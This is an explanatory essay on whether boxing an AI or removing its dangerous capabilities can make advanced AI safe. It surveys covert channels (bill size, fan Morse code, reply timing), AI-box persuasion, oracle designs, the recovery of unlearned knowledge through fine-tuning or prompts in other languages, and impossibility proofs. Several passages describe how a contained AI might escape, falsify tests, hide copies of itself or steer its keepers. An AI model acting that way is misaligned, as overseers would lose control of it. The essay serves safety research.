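# Containing an AI and Erasing Its Dangerous Capabilities: Can Either Make Advanced AI Safe?

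## What it means to contain an AI or to remove a capability from it

Containment and capability removal are two proposals for making a dangerous artificial intelligence (AI) system safe without changing its goals. Containment, also known as boxing, limits the system's contact with the world through physical, software or procedural barriers. Capability removal tries to leave the system without certain knowledge or skills, such as how to culture a pathogen or break into a computer network. Biologists similarly keep a dangerous microbe behind airlocks or weaken it until it can no longer cause disease. Researchers disagree about whether either approach could work for artificial general intelligence (AGI), meaning AI that performs at a human level on most cognitive tasks.

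### Models, weights and agents

Most of the systems at issue are language models, programs that take in text and predict what comes next, one token (a word or a piece of a word) at a time. A model's predictions depend on its weights, a long list of numbers that it uses to transform its input. An automated process called training sets these numbers. It starts with random weights, compares the model's predictions with real text, adjusts each weight in the direction that would have improved the prediction, and repeats this over an enormous body of writing. Developers call this stage pretraining. It leaves grammar, history, programming and chemistry mixed together in the same weights, with none labeled "chemistry" for an engineer to find and delete.

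Fine-tuning means training the finished model further on a smaller set of data, such as examples of helpful answers or of refusals. It costs far less than pretraining, and anyone who has the weights can do it. Some companies keep their weights on their own servers, so outsiders can only send the model prompts. Others release open-weight models, which anyone can download and alter.

An AI agent is a model that a program has connected to tools, such as a web browser, an email account or a command line. When the model writes a command, the program runs it and returns the result as text, and the model continues, perhaps for hours. Developers often run agents in a sandbox, a software environment meant to keep a program from affecting anything outside it, but any tool that reaches beyond the sandbox gives the agent a way to do so.

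### Misuse, and aims of the AI's own

One danger is that a person uses a model's knowledge to do harm, which can happen even if the model has no goals of its own. In *Beyond Data Filtering*, Shilov, Cloud and colleagues (2025) give this danger as the reason for their work on removing capabilities. Their examples range from software exploits to chemical, biological and nuclear weapons.

The other danger is a system that pursues aims its makers did not intend. In *Guidelines for Artificial Intelligence Containment*, Babcock, Kramar and Yampolskiy (2017) start from a theory of "basic AI drives". It holds that an advanced AI with almost any goal will also come to seek ways to preserve itself, improve itself and gain more resources, because these help it achieve that goal. Such an AI might falsify the tests its developers run, hide dormant copies of itself in the firmware of devices, or break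 into computers on the internet. They argue that even if the theory is false, it gives a useful upper bound on how hard containment could be.

A safeguard against one danger may do nothing about the other. Containing a model does not stop a customer from getting a harmful recipe from it, because the answer goes out through the channel that the designers left open. Deleting a model's knowledge of pathogens does not stop it from copying itself to a rented server.

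### Limiting what an AI can do, or shaping what it wants

The standard classification of such proposals comes from the philosopher Nick Bostrom's 2014 book *Superintelligence*, which concerns AI far more capable than any human. A table in *Superintelligence Cannot be Contained* (Alfonseca, Cebrian and colleagues, 2021) lists Bostrom's two classes of method. Capability control limits what the AI can do, while motivation selection tries to give it goals that serve human interests.

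Bostrom lists four main kinds of capability control:

- Boxing restricts the AI's channels to the world, both physical and informational.
- Incentive methods arrange the AI's surroundings so that cooperation pays, for example through a reward that humans control.
- Stunting runs the AI on inferior hardware or gives it inferior data.
- Tripwires shut the AI down automatically if it crosses some boundary.

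To shape an AI's motivation, developers might write ethical rules into it directly, as in Isaac Asimov's laws of robotics, or teach it to stay within narrow limits. They might instead give it a procedure for working out better moral rules, or start with a mind that is already benign, such as a human one, and enhance it.

Containment is boxing, often with tripwires added, and capability removal is a targeted form of stunting. According to *Superintelligence 13*, a reading-group guide to the book, Bostrom doubted that developers could stunt an AI enough to make it safe and still have something useful, and warned that a strong AI may infer a great deal from very little information. Both strategies limit what an AI can do without changing its goals, so if those goals are bad, safety depends entirely on the limits holding. In the philosopher John Danaher's summary for the Institute for Ethics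 and Emerging Technologies (IEET), Bostrom holds that developers must have their methods in place before an AI reaches superintelligence, because it may be impossible to constrain afterwards.

### From confined programs to confined minds

Containment began as a problem in computer security. Lampson (1973), in *A Note on the Confinement Problem*, considered a customer who runs someone else's program on private data and wants to be sure that the program will not pass the data back to its owner. It is easy to stop the program from writing to the owner's files or sending messages, but it could also encode data in the size of its bill. It could alternate between heavy computing and heavy disk use, so that another program on the same machine reads the message from the changes in speed. Lampson called this kind of side effect a covert channel, since nobody intended it to carry information, and pointed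 out that a suitable code can send data reliably through even a very faint effect. Forbidding the program to call any other program would prevent leaks, but Lampson judged this "quite impractical" because even routine operating system services can carry a signal. A customer willing to tolerate some leakage could instead cap its rate.

Lampson's program merely carried out its owner's scheme. Twenty years later, the mathematician and novelist Vernor Vinge considered an intelligent prisoner instead. The engineer Eric Drexler had argued that rules or physical confinement would let people examine and use the results of superhuman machines safely. Vinge (1993), in *The Coming Technological Singularity*, answered with a thought experiment in which a person is shut in a house and has only limited communication with masters who think a million times more slowly. A year of the prisoner's thinking takes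 about half a minute of the masters' time. Vinge thought that, over some years, the prisoner would surely come up with "helpful advice" that also brought about its release. Blocking covert channels would not prevent this, because the prisoner escapes through the output its keepers asked for. The analogy assumes that more time to think makes the prisoner better at steering other people, which Vinge took as obvious and did not argue for.

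Eliezer Yudkowsky, a writer on AI risk, tested this on people in the AI-box games of 2002, in which one player plays the AI and tries to persuade a gatekeeper to release it. The computer scientist Roman Yampolskiy then combined the security problem with that of the intelligent prisoner. *Leakproofing the singularity* (Yampolskiy, 2011) defined an "Artificial Intelligence Confinement Problem" and proposed a protocol for a more secure box. His later essay, *The AI containment problem*, credits Lampson with the original question and describes a new covert channel, in which an AI that controls its processor's cooling fan could signal in Morse code. Yampolskiy meant the protocol only to give researchers a little time, and he later argued in *On the Controllability of Artificial Intelligence* (Yampolskiy, 2022) that people cannot fully control advanced AI.

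### Four senses in which a capability can be gone

With a box, it is at least clear what failure would look like. Removal is harder to pin down, because people who say that a model has lost a capability may mean any of four things:

- The model does not show the capability in ordinary use or on ordinary tests.
- No prompt brings it out, however cleverly someone words the request.
- The information is absent from the weights.
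- Regaining the capability is expensive in data, computing and skill.

An experiment with languages shows how much these can differ. Luo, Lee and colleagues (2026), in *Two Timescales of Forgetting in Fine-tuning of Language Models*, pretrained a small model on passages written in English or French, chosen at random, then fine-tuned it on English alone. Its French output collapsed well before the hundredth training step. The output alone would suggest that the model had forgotten French.

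Luo and colleagues then compared the model's internal representations, the numbers it computes on the way to a prediction, for real French sentences and for the same sentences in scrambled order. A model that has lost its French represents the two alike, which began to happen here only after about a hundred training steps. When the researchers put French back into the training data before that point, the language returned at once, but relearning was much harder afterward. Pairing English with Turkish, a far less similar language, gave much the same result.

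The gap in time has a fairly simple explanation, which Luo and colleagues tested on models trained on an artificial grammar. Fine-tuning pushes steadily against the unwanted output. If each step moves the weights by an amount η (the learning rate) in a constant direction, after *t* steps they have moved about η*t*. Nothing pushes against the underlying representations, which decay because random jitter in the updates builds up. A random walk covers only about η√*t* in the same number of steps. The time to travel a given distance is therefore proportional to 1/η for the output and to 1/η² for the representations. Cutting the learning rate to a third should triple the first time and multiply the second by nine, and measurements at three learning rates fitted this pattern.

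Luo and colleagues also prompted the fine-tuned grammar models with text that used the deleted rules. The models could still interpret it, but they almost always continued with permitted rules only. A capability can therefore fail to appear under simple prompting while the representations behind it remain intact. Changing the language of the prompt can be enough to reveal it, however. *Layer-Targeted Multilingual Knowledge Erasure in Large Language Models* (2026) reports that knowledge erased in one language often remains accessible through others. A tester who asked only in English could certify that knowledge had been removed when a question in another language would still retrieve it.

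A model may still contain the information behind a capability even when that capability is hard to regain. In the grammar experiments, the time needed to relearn deleted rules began to rise while the representations were still intact, because continued fine-tuning kept making those rules less probable. The simplest rules took longer to restore than a new model took to learn them from scratch.

Many researchers nevertheless measure how much effort it takes to recover a removed capability, since an attacker would have to make that effort. *Distillation Robustifies Unlearning* (2025) uses fine-tuning on the forget set, the material that the model should have lost, as its main test, and takes as its ideal a model that never saw the material. Shilov and colleagues ran this kind of test on models trained on English Wikipedia. After a standard method of unlearning (removal by altering an already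 trained model), training on 13 million tokens of biology text returned a model's knowledge of biology to its normal level. When they instead trained a model so that this knowledge collected in parts of the network that they could later delete, recovery took 92 million tokens. *Position* (2026) reserves the word "unlearning" for cases where the result matches, at least approximately, a model trained without the material, and classes anything less as suppression or editing.

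Which sense of removal matters depends on who is trying to get the capability back. If a company keeps the weights on its own servers, outsiders can only prompt the model, so resistance to prompting may be enough. Anyone who downloads an open-weight model can fine-tune it, so what matters there is how hard it is to restore the capability. An AI with aims of its own might look up the missing knowledge or work it out again, so even removing that knowledge completely from the weights gives little assurance that the AI will remain without the capability.

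### What safety for AGI would require

A safeguard can be worth having and still fall far short of making AGI safe. With today's systems, it is worthwhile if it stops most accidents or keeps most people who want a weapon from getting one. For AGI, the barrier has to hold against a system that equals or surpasses the people who built it, including by routes none of them imagined. Lampson admitted that his 1973 list of leaks covered only those he had been able to think of. The barrier also has to hold while the AI does the work that justified building it. It may have to hold the first time, because in many of the scenarios that worry Babcock and colleagues, an escape leaves no second chance.

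A control method also has to remain useful once other people build similar systems with less care. *Superintelligence 13* compares boxing, stunting and tripwires to a slowdown in AI research, in that they help while people look for something better, but an uncontrolled AI could still overtake the controlled one. The guide adds that this view may be too pessimistic, since a controlled AI might be almost as useful as one that shares its makers' goals, or might at least help them reach a more stable situation.

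Some critics think that Bostrom makes control sound harder than it is. In a review quoted in the guide, the science writer Brian Clegg wanted more thought about ways to cut an AI's power, if necessary by shutting down the power station. Babcock and colleagues, who set out to design better containment systems, make a more modest claim for them. They accept that containment is not a long-term solution, but want developers to use it to test early AGIs safely while working on how to make them learn human values and accept correction.

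## The argument that a contained AI cannot be both safe and useful

Eliezer Yudkowsky and Nate Soares of the Machine Intelligence Research Institute make the best-known objection to containment in *Can developers just keep the AI in a box?*, part of the online material for their 2025 book on the dangers of superintelligence. They write that keeping an AI from affecting the world is not hard, since one could bury the computers in a dozen meters of concrete and let nobody near them, but that it becomes a problem when somebody wants to get something out of the AI.

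### How Alice becomes the AI's hands

Their argument has four steps:

1. An AI that has no effect on the world is safe, but it is also useless.
2. Using an AI means letting it affect the world, if only through a person who acts on what it says.
3. People want a superintelligence for feats that no human can manage, so whoever carries out its plans will not fully understand them.
4. A person who carries out plans without understanding them can do harm for the planner as easily as good.

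If all four hold, an AI with bad aims becomes dangerous at the same point that it becomes useful. Yudkowsky and Soares give the example of an AI that may talk to only one person, Alice, who is supposed to turn its instructions into new technology. Alice orders parts, mixes compounds and runs programs whose purpose she only partly understands. Yudkowsky and Soares argue that the AI can then act on the physical world through her.

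A contained AI could cause harm without persuading anyone to release it, though many readers take the argument to be about manipulation. Yudkowsky and Soares do think that a smart enough AI could talk a gatekeeper into releasing it. But suppose Alice is immune to every kind of persuasion and keeps the AI locked up for the rest of her life. If she builds a machine to its design and the machine does something she did not foresee, the harm happens with the AI still in its box. Unlike Vinge's prisoner, who used helpful advice to get out of the house, this AI does not need to get out, so choosing more stubborn gatekeepers would not solve the problem.

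The first two steps are close to truisms. Even a thermometer affects the world, because people read it and dress accordingly. The argument depends mainly on the claim that people cannot understand what they are asked to do, which Yudkowsky defended in his 2022 essay *AGI Ruin*. An AI that is smarter than people in some field considers options that they do not, and its outputs take effect in a world that nobody fully understands, so nobody can tell by inspecting an output whether its consequences will be good. Someone from the thirteenth century could study the complete design of an air conditioner and not see why the air comes out cold, because the design relies on physical laws that they have never heard of. Yudkowsky concludes that an AI whose plans people can fully follow must be much weaker than they are in that field. Even an equally smart human could deceive them about a plan.

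The argument is too strong as a general rule, because checking an answer is often far easier than finding it. Someone who could never factor a 300-digit number can multiply two proposed factors and check the result, however clever or hostile the source. But much of engineering and medicine has no such test. A trial can show that a drug cures a disease but can't rule out other effects ten years later, and a hostile designer may know in advance what the trial will measure. How much the dilemma matters therefore depends on how much of the work people want from an AI can be checked reliably even when the AI is trying to deceive them.

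### Whether developers would use a box at all

Yudkowsky and Soares also answer the question in their title more bluntly, with "They won't." They recall skeptics telling them fifteen years ago that nobody would be foolish enough to give an advanced AI much freedom. Companies now train AIs on computers with an internet connection, let them run code, and sell products that read their customers' email and calendars. Limits on what the code can do often fail. Yudkowsky and Soares cite 2024 research that found 20 vulnerabilities, 19 of which let an attacker run code remotely, in 11 frameworks for connecting language models to other software. More access makes an AI more profitable, and they argue that a company that kept its AI tightly boxed would lose control of the future to a more reckless competitor.

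Economic trends give some reason to expect this pressure to grow. *From AGI to ASI*, a Google DeepMind report (Genewein, Franklin and colleagues, 2026), estimates that the computing cost of a fixed AI task falls at least fourfold each year. At that rate, a job that costs $1 billion today would cost about $1,000 in ten years. Tasks that still require a person, such as a gatekeeper's review of every output before anyone acts on it, would then become bottlenecks, which would add to the pressure to automate them.

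Surveys of businesses in 2026 fit the prediction only in part. According to PYMNTS's *Companies Trust AI’s Advice but Not Its Actions* (2026), every wholesale firm in its July survey let AI agents retrieve information but not carry out actions, as did 90% of retailers and 85% of construction firms. Even firms that give agents more freedom have become warier. Plumb (2026), in *The share of enterprises trusting AI agents to make production changes*, describes VentureBeat's August survey of organizations that deploy autonomous agents. It found that 56% let agents make some changes to live systems with automated checks but no human review, or were preparing to do so within a year, down from 75% in July.

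So businesses are keeping some limits on AI. But the 19-point fall in one month may owe as much to who answered as to any change of mind, and the 56% combines firms that already skip human review with firms that only plan to. Look-up access is also not a box in Yudkowsky and Soares's sense, because an agent that reads a company's records and reports to staff affects the world through them. The surveys cover customers, not the developers who decide how to train a model and what to connect it to. On this evidence, commercial pressure has taken AI systems out of any strict box but has not removed all limits on them.

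Governments could change the incentives, and Yudkowsky and Soares allow that a "radical change of course" might alter their forecast. They think boxing would fail even then, because a boxed AI cannot be both safe and useful.

### Oracles

The simplest attempt to escape the dilemma is an AI that only answers questions. Armstrong, Sandberg and Bostrom (2012), in *Thinking inside the box*, called this an Oracle AI and found that even this narrow design raises considerable difficulties. Bloom and Multicore, in *AI Boxing (Containment)*, list safeguards that Armstrong et al. and Yampolskiy discuss in addition to isolation, such as regularly resetting the AI's memory.

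An oracle can still provide most of what people would want from an expert adviser, including forecasts, explanations and designs. The hope is that a person will catch bad advice before acting on it. This assumes, contrary to the argument, that people can judge the plans they carry out. That assumption is reasonable for questions an expert could check. But a person given a design beyond human understanding cannot judge it, and so is in the same position as Alice.

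An oracle can also cause trouble without any hostile aim. *Counterfactual Planning in AGI Systems* (2021) points out that an oracle rewarded for answers that come true may phrase its answers so that they cause the events they predict. But people who ask about future risks want warnings that lead them to prevent those events.

### An oracle that earns nothing when people read its answer

Armstrong and O'Rourke (2017), in *Safe Uses of AI Oracles*, tried to remove the motive for manipulation. They assumed the worst about the oracle's abilities: it is arbitrarily intelligent, and at least one of the answers it could give would lead to its escape. Their "counterfactual oracle" then works as follows:

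- People ask about something that a machine can measure later, such as a company's profit next quarter.
- Usually, the system shuts the oracle down with a reward of zero, and only then do people read the answer.
- Occasionally, at random, the system hides the answer from everyone. This is an erasure event. An automatic scorer waits for the true figure and rewards the oracle for accuracy.

Call the true figure *F* and the answer *o*, and let *I* be 1 if an erasure happens and 0 if it does not. A suitable reward is −*I*(*F* − *o*)², the squared error with a minus sign, counted only after an erasure. The expected squared error is smallest when *o* is the average value that the oracle expects *F* to take. Only erased answers count, so the best answer is

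*o* = E[*F* | erasure],

the expected figure in a world where nobody reads the prediction. In that world the answer cannot influence *F*, so a self-fulfilling prophecy earns nothing. In the worlds where people do read it, the oracle is already off and its reward is fixed.

Armstrong and O'Rourke tried this on a small neural network that predicted the profits of 26 imaginary companies. When nobody saw the prediction, each company earned a set amount. When the prediction was public, investors reacted, and the company earned 70% of that amount plus 60% of the predicted amount. A company that would have earned 6 therefore earned 7.8 if the oracle announced 6. The network learned to predict the undisturbed profits almost perfectly, but its error on the public ones never went away. An oracle rewarded for public accuracy would do best to announce 10.5 for that company, because the announcement would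 itself cause a profit of exactly 10.5 (70% of 6 plus 60% of 10.5).

This design is useful for forecasting things that an automatic system can score, but much less useful for invention. Asking whether a new medical treatment will work is informative only if someone tests the treatment whenever an erasure happens. The design also rules out asking a second oracle the same question after an erasure, because the first would then be predicting a world in which people read the second one's answer.

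Armstrong and O'Rourke accept that people will act on answers they cannot check, but deny that the AI has any reason to exploit this. Their claim holds only if the AI wants the reward its designers defined and cannot tamper with the scorer. In *AGI Ruin*, Yudkowsky disputes the first condition, arguing that training a system on an exact objective does not produce a system that keeps pursuing that objective in new circumstances. If training has left an AI with some other aim, the erasures neither reduce its reason to give people a harmful answer nor prevent it from doing so.

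Heitzig (2026), in *Unbiased Canonical Set-Valued Oracles via Lattice Theory*, objects on different grounds that the counterfactual answer describes the wrong world, because it assumes nobody will read the forecast when the person asking intends to. This matters little for a weather forecast but a great deal for a founder who asks how likely her startup is to succeed when her investors will also see the answer. If the oracle announces 10%, the investors leave and 10% is correct. If it announces 90%, they stay and 90% is correct. Choosing between these answers means making a decision about the founder's life, and her question gives no basis for that choice.

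Heitzig's remedy is to have the oracle report a set of values chosen by a rule fixed in advance. The rule selects the smallest set that stays true however the reader narrows it down. In simple cases, this is the range between the figure that would hold if the oracle gave no answer and the figure a reader would reach by asking repeatedly until the answer stopped changing. For the imaginary company above, the range would be roughly 6 to 10.5. The rule leaves a sincere oracle no choice about what to report, but it depends on the oracle reporting its own estimates honestly.

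A newer line of work tries to secure that honesty during training. In *Safety from Honesty in a Disinterested AI Predictor*, Bengio, Richardson and colleagues (2026) observe that earlier work on oracles tried to contain a superintelligence that already existed. They propose instead to train a predictor without ever rewarding it for the effects of its predictions, so that it is very unlikely to develop preferences at all. Their argument covers harm from the predictor's own hidden goals, but not harm from people who misuse it or build it into an agent. If this works, the predictor is safe because it has no bad aims, so its safety does not show that people could safely use an AI that has them.

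### Limiting the answer to ten bits

Armstrong and O'Rourke's other design, the low-bandwidth oracle, restricts how much the AI can say. The AI chooses from a list of permitted answers written by people, and it pursues only the reward for its next reply. Armstrong and O'Rourke deny that every useful channel must also allow a harmful message.

Suppose that each reply is ten bits long. There are then 2¹⁰ = 1,024 possible replies, so the AI can influence events in at most 1,024 ways, however clever it is. If one conceivable answer in a million were harmful, and people chose the 1,024 possible replies at random, the chance of including a harmful one would be about 0.1%.

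Nobody knows the true proportion, though, and nobody draws up such a list at random. A laboratory might list 1,024 candidate drugs and ask an AI which to test first. Ten bits are too few to spell out the recipe for a new poison, but if one drug on the list causes a slow and irreversible illness, they are enough to pick it. If chemists have already established that every drug on the list is harmless, the worst the AI can do is waste their time. The reply is ten bits long in both cases, but the danger differs because it depends on what people will do in response to each possible reply. Even one bit could be too much if it decides between two plans and one of them is ruinous.

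Checking becomes harder when the AI is used repeatedly. Twenty replies of ten bits each come to 200 bits, about as much as 25 characters of plain text. Checking every permitted answer to each question separately would take 20,480 checks. But answers that are harmless separately may be dangerous together, and there are 2²⁰⁰ (about 10⁶⁰) possible sequences of replies. Armstrong and O'Rourke give the example of people who trust messages of up to five bits but want a ten-bit answer, so they ask two oracles for half each. If they cannot check the first half until the second arrives, each oracle can supply half of a dangerous message. The safe procedure is to verify and reward each reply before asking the next question.

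Timing can also add to the total. If the AI can choose which second of a minute to reply in, its 1,024 options become 61,440, or almost 16 bits. This is Lampson's covert channel again, and the remedy is to release every answer at a fixed time.

The remaining use is helping people choose among options they already have. Armstrong and O'Rourke suggest, for instance, asking the oracle which of several research projects to fund, funding both its choice and one picked at random, and rewarding the oracle according to how much better its choice did.

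### Answers that come with a proof

Yudkowsky has described a still stricter system, which he grants might be safe. People choose a mathematical statement and write it in a formal language. The AI looks for a proof and passes it to a checker, a simple program that tests whether each step follows from the ones before. The checker reports only whether the proof is valid, and the system then destroys the proof unread. The AI cannot smuggle a message into the answer, because the statement already determines what the answer is. If the statement has no proof, a sound checker will reject whatever the AI submits, however intelligent the AI is. *Provably safe systems* (2023) likewise observes that even the most powerful AGI cannot prove an incorrect theorem.

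The design contradicts the claim that people cannot check the work of something smarter than themselves. Yudkowsky objected that it would be useless for anything that mattered. He expected it to advance some fields of mathematics by decades but contribute little to AI safety research, where the hard part is working out which theorem to prove.

*Pivotal acts using an unaligned AGI*, a post on the forum LessWrong, argues that the same safeguard could yield much more than a yes or no. Suppose engineers want a circuit that meets a formal specification. Many circuits might qualify, and Paul Christiano's earlier post *Cryptographic Boxes for Unfriendly AI* noted that an AI can influence people through its choice among valid solutions. The engineers can remove that choice by asking for the shortest valid design, or the first in alphabetical order if several are equally short, so that only one answer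 is correct.

They obtain it through a series of yes-or-no questions. Is there a valid design shorter than 1,000 bits? Is there one of this length that begins with a 0? To justify a "yes", the AI shows the checker such a design. A "no" is harder to justify, because the AI has to show that no such design exists. The post proposes using interactive proofs for this, in which the checker asks follow-up questions based on random numbers that the AI cannot see, so that a false claim almost always leads to a contradiction. A theorem in computer science (IP = PSPACE) shows that this method can verify the answer to any problem that a computer could solve with a moderate amount of memory, however long the computation would take. It is unclear whether an AI could feasibly produce the required replies.

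A 1,000-bit design would leave the box in this way without the AI choosing any of its bits, whereas the AI could choose all 200 bits in the earlier example. But the AI can still refuse to answer, and by withholding some proofs and supplying others, it might lead people to ask different questions and so guide them toward its own plan. The post calls this a "potentially fatal obstacle" and suggests that people fix the order of their questions in advance and count a late answer as a refusal.

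AI systems can now produce the kind of proofs that were hypothetical when Yudkowsky made his objection. The 2026 results that Genewein and colleagues list include a batch of hundreds of mathematical manuscripts, many of them in the proof-checking language Lean, and a Lean proof of the Aaronson–Ambainis conjecture. The conjecture implies, roughly, that quantum computers have only a limited advantage on problems without special structure. Even a bare "yes" to it would have been useful, because researchers would know where not to look for large speed-ups. But the strict design would have withheld the reasons, which are much of what mathematicians want from a proof.

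Software may benefit more, because people mainly want a program that works. *Provably Safe AI* (Tegmark, 2025) proposes using powerful neural networks to write code along with a proof that it meets its specification, and then running the code instead of the network. By late 2025 this succeeded on 82% of tasks in Dafny (a language built for verification), 44% in Rust and 27% in Lean. Tegmark's team was applying the method to the messaging app Signal. Unlike the one-bit design, this method lets the AI choose any program that meets the specification, so the program can do anything the specification doesn't forbid. For example, an app proven to encrypt every message correctly could still record who is talking to whom.

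So the proof-only design is more useful than Yudkowsky allowed, at least for mathematics and for software whose purpose people can state exactly. For other tasks, stating the purpose is difficult. *A List of things I might do with a Proof Oracle* proposes twenty uses for a perfect theorem-prover, from designing computer chips to creating a provably "helpful, harmless and honest" chatbot. Commenters replied that the hard part of most of these uses is writing the formal statement, and the post's author estimated that only two or three would be practical with systems built before the singularity.

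*Provably safe systems* proposes that machines that synthesize DNA run only with a proof of safety. Such a proof can only be about a mathematical model of the human body, so a hostile AI could look for a molecule that is harmless in the model but deadly to a person.

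## What has been proved about containment

Several authors have tried to prove mathematically that containment is impossible. In the best-known attempt, *Superintelligence Cannot be Contained*, Alfonseca and colleagues conclude that total containment is impossible because of "fundamental limits inherent to computing itself". Their proof is correct, but it rules out much less than the title suggests. It builds on a 1930s result about programs that never finish.

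### The halting problem

Some programs finish and others run forever. The halting problem is to write a single program that can take any program and its input and correctly determine whether it will finish. Alan Turing and Alonzo Church independently showed that no such program can exist.

Suppose a program, *H*, could correctly predict whether any program would finish on any input. One could then write a program, *C*, that takes the text of a program and uses *H* to predict whether that program would finish if given its own text as input. If *H* predicts that it would finish, *C* loops forever, and otherwise *C* stops. When *C* is given its own text, whatever *H* predicts about *C* is wrong, so *H* cannot exist.

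Running a program will eventually show that it finishes, if it does, but cannot show that it never will, because a program still going after a million steps might stop on the next.

### From halting to harm

Alfonseca and colleagues turn this into a result about dangerous programs:

1. Suppose there is a perfect harm-checker, which takes any program and its input and always determines correctly whether running it would harm people.
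2. Take any computation *T*. It runs in isolation, so the computation itself cannot hurt anyone.
3. Write a program that runs *T* and, if *T* finishes, carries out a harmful action.
4. This program does harm if *T* finishes and is harmless if *T* runs forever.
5. The harm-checker's verdict on the program therefore reveals whether *T* finishes. Since *T* could be any computation, the harm-checker would solve the halting problem, which is impossible.

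The result for programs in general extends to a superintelligence under the assumption that the AI can run any program, on input as complex as the state of the world, and that at least one of the actions open to it is harmful. Predicting what the AI will do is then as hard as predicting what every program will do.

Every checker therefore misjudges at least one program or never reaches a verdict on it. But some checker gives the right answer for any given program. The program is either harmful or harmless, so either a checker that always answers "harmful" or one that always answers "harmless" is right about it. The theorem doesn't settle whether people can establish that a particular AI is safe.

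The theorem also uses an unusual definition of containment. Alfonseca and colleagues count a machine as containable only if a control strategy stops it when there is reason to predict harm and lets it act otherwise. A computer under a dozen meters of concrete fails that test because the concrete blocks harmless actions too, yet people can be safe from it without predicting what it will do. The theorem therefore applies to a filter that allows harmless actions and does not apply to a barrier that blocks everything.

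### Arbitrary programs and particular ones

The following month, Cambridge's Centre for the Study of Existential Risk (CSER) published *Response to 'Superintelligence cannot be contained'* (2021), which traces the core of the proof to Henry Gordon Rice. Rice showed in 1953 that no general procedure can decide whether an arbitrary program has a given behavioral property. Engineers still routinely predict what particular programs will do. Similarly, Pythagoras' theorem has a proof even though no procedure can settle every mathematical statement.

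Even *On Controllability of AI* (2020), whose author thinks powerful AI is uncontainable, describes the theorem as holding "only for arbitrary programs".

Alfonseca and colleagues anticipated the objection, so they assume that a superintelligence can run any program. CSER answers that developers could build an AI that does not run arbitrary subroutines, and that it would not need to run them to solve hard problems. This is right in principle, but many of today's agents write and run code in general-purpose languages, and forbidding that would make them much less useful. CSER also accepts that the consequences of a complex program may be very hard to predict in practice.

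The impossibility result matters more when a hostile AI chooses the programs than when they are random. Pérez-Acle (2026), in *No finite rulebook can certify every safe program*, generated 2.2 million random programs in a toy language and tested them for a forbidden action. About 1.6% were unsafe. Watching each program for 64 steps missed only two of the unsafe ones, and watching for 128 steps missed none. Alfonseca and colleagues likewise accept that a checker's error rate could be made arbitrarily small. But a hostile AI would look for programs that its checker gets wrong, and the proof shows how to write one for any fixed imperfect checker.

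### Refusing whatever cannot be verified

The proof does not apply to a checker that lets a program run only if it can verify that the program is safe. Such a checker rejects many harmless programs because it cannot verify them. The Linux operating system checks eBPF programs, which extend its core, this way.

Pérez-Acle shows that such a checker must reject some safe programs. One example is a program that searches for a certificate of its own safety and does something forbidden if it finds one. A reliable checker can never certify this program, so the search never succeeds and the program never does anything forbidden.

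That program is useless and contrived, but other examples are less contrived. Goldbach's conjecture holds that every even number above 2 is the sum of two primes. A program only a few lines long could check the even numbers in turn and do something forbidden if it found an exception. The program is safe if the conjecture is true, but nobody can certify that it is safe without proving the conjecture.

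How well cautious checks work on ordinary programs depends on how complicated the programs are and on what they must not do. Pérez-Acle ran all 483,641 valid programs of up to four instructions in the toy language. Methods that give no verdict without proof correctly settled whether a program would take the forbidden action in 98.2% of cases. For a rule that the public output must not depend on a secret, they settled 42.6% of the programs whose status was known. A cruder check, which accepts a machine only if the forbidden action appears nowhere in it, accepted 71.9% of the safe machines with three internal states but 47.3% of those with five. These are toy systems, so the percentages do not carry over to AI, but a useful AI is vastly more complicated than any of them.

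### Building the system so that people can check it

Developers could build an AI from parts they have already verified instead of inspecting the finished system. In *On the Undecidability of Artificial Intelligence Alignment*, Melo, Máximo and colleagues (2024) accept that no procedure can decide whether an arbitrary AI is aligned, meaning that its outputs satisfy a chosen standard. They point out that developers could still assemble an unlimited number of provably aligned systems from a finite set of proven operations. Melo and colleagues would also require the AI always to stop after finitely many steps.

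Building AI from verified parts would mean giving up the way developers now make it. Training produces billions of weights that no engineer chose, and nobody has shown how to get comparable abilities any other way. Someone would also have to define precisely what the AI must not do. The operation forbidden in these proofs is a single instruction with a fixed meaning, and no programming language has an instruction for harming people.

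In *The Unverifiability of Artificial General Intelligence (AGI) Alignment, Static and Dynamic*, Gumbau Mezquita (2026) responds to Melo and colleagues that a check on one finite system does not extend to whatever that system rewrites itself into. No algorithm can decide in general whether a safety property will still hold after the system's next modification. Gumbau Mezquita concludes that only narrow AI can have a lasting certificate of safety, and that supervising one AGI with another does not solve the problem, because the supervisor would need certifying too.

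This goes further than the proof does. The theorem covers modification in general, but developers can choose which modifications to permit, for example by requiring a proof of safety before each change takes effect. Gumbau Mezquita includes that option but notes that the AI must halt during each check and forgo every good change whose proof is too hard to find. A simple proof checker is enough for this, so the checker need not be an AGI.

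### Limiting the number of steps

A perfect checker becomes possible if the program may run for only a fixed number of steps. To find out whether a program will do something forbidden in its first million steps, one can run it for that many steps in a sandbox and watch. *Core Safety Values for Provably Corrigible Agents* (2025) reaches a similar result for AI agents. A verifier can efficiently check safety over a fixed period, but no oversight scheme of finite power can certify safety over unlimited time.

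Reading a program's code cannot give an answer that is always right much faster than running the program. Pérez-Acle proves this with a variant of the contrary program *C*. This variant runs the checker on itself and, if the checker answers before time is up, does the opposite of what it predicted. A checker that is never wrong therefore needs roughly as many steps as the program is allowed. Pérez-Acle tested eight checkers against programs written to defeat them, with limits from 8 to 1,024 steps. The checker that ran the program for the full time was right every time. The other seven, including one that ran it for half the time, were wrong at every limit.

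Real computers have finite memory, so in principle exhaustive checking could settle any question about them. But a program with *m* bits of memory has 2^*m* possible states. For 100 bits that is about 10³⁰ states, and a computer checking a billion billion of them a second would need 40,000 years to finish.

A trial run also has to use the inputs that the AI will receive outside, which nobody knows in full. Limiting the number of steps in a computation doesn't limit its consequences. For example, an AI might take one second to print the design of a drug that causes an illness ten years later.

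People who run a program in a sandbox do not need to predict what it will do, because the sandbox can block a forbidden action when the program attempts it. This is containment in the ordinary sense, and the halting problem does not rule it out. However, the sandbox blocks only the actions its designers thought to forbid.

### Haider's wider list

Haider's *The Impossibility of AI Containment* combines the halting argument with arguments from incompleteness, indeterminacy, incorrigibility and unverifiability. They target "complete control", which requires people to predict an AI's actions fully and ensure that it meets safety requirements in every possible situation. That is a far higher standard than a working box has to meet.

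The incompleteness argument starts from Gödel's theorem that any sufficiently powerful and consistent formal system contains statements it can neither prove nor disprove. By analogy, no AI can obey the order "Disobey this order." This is true but does not undermine containment, because a locked door does not depend on the AI obeying orders. The indeterminacy argument is that people cannot write down morality as a set of rules. This is a serious problem for giving an AI good values, but a rule such as "no network connection" does not require a theory of ethics.

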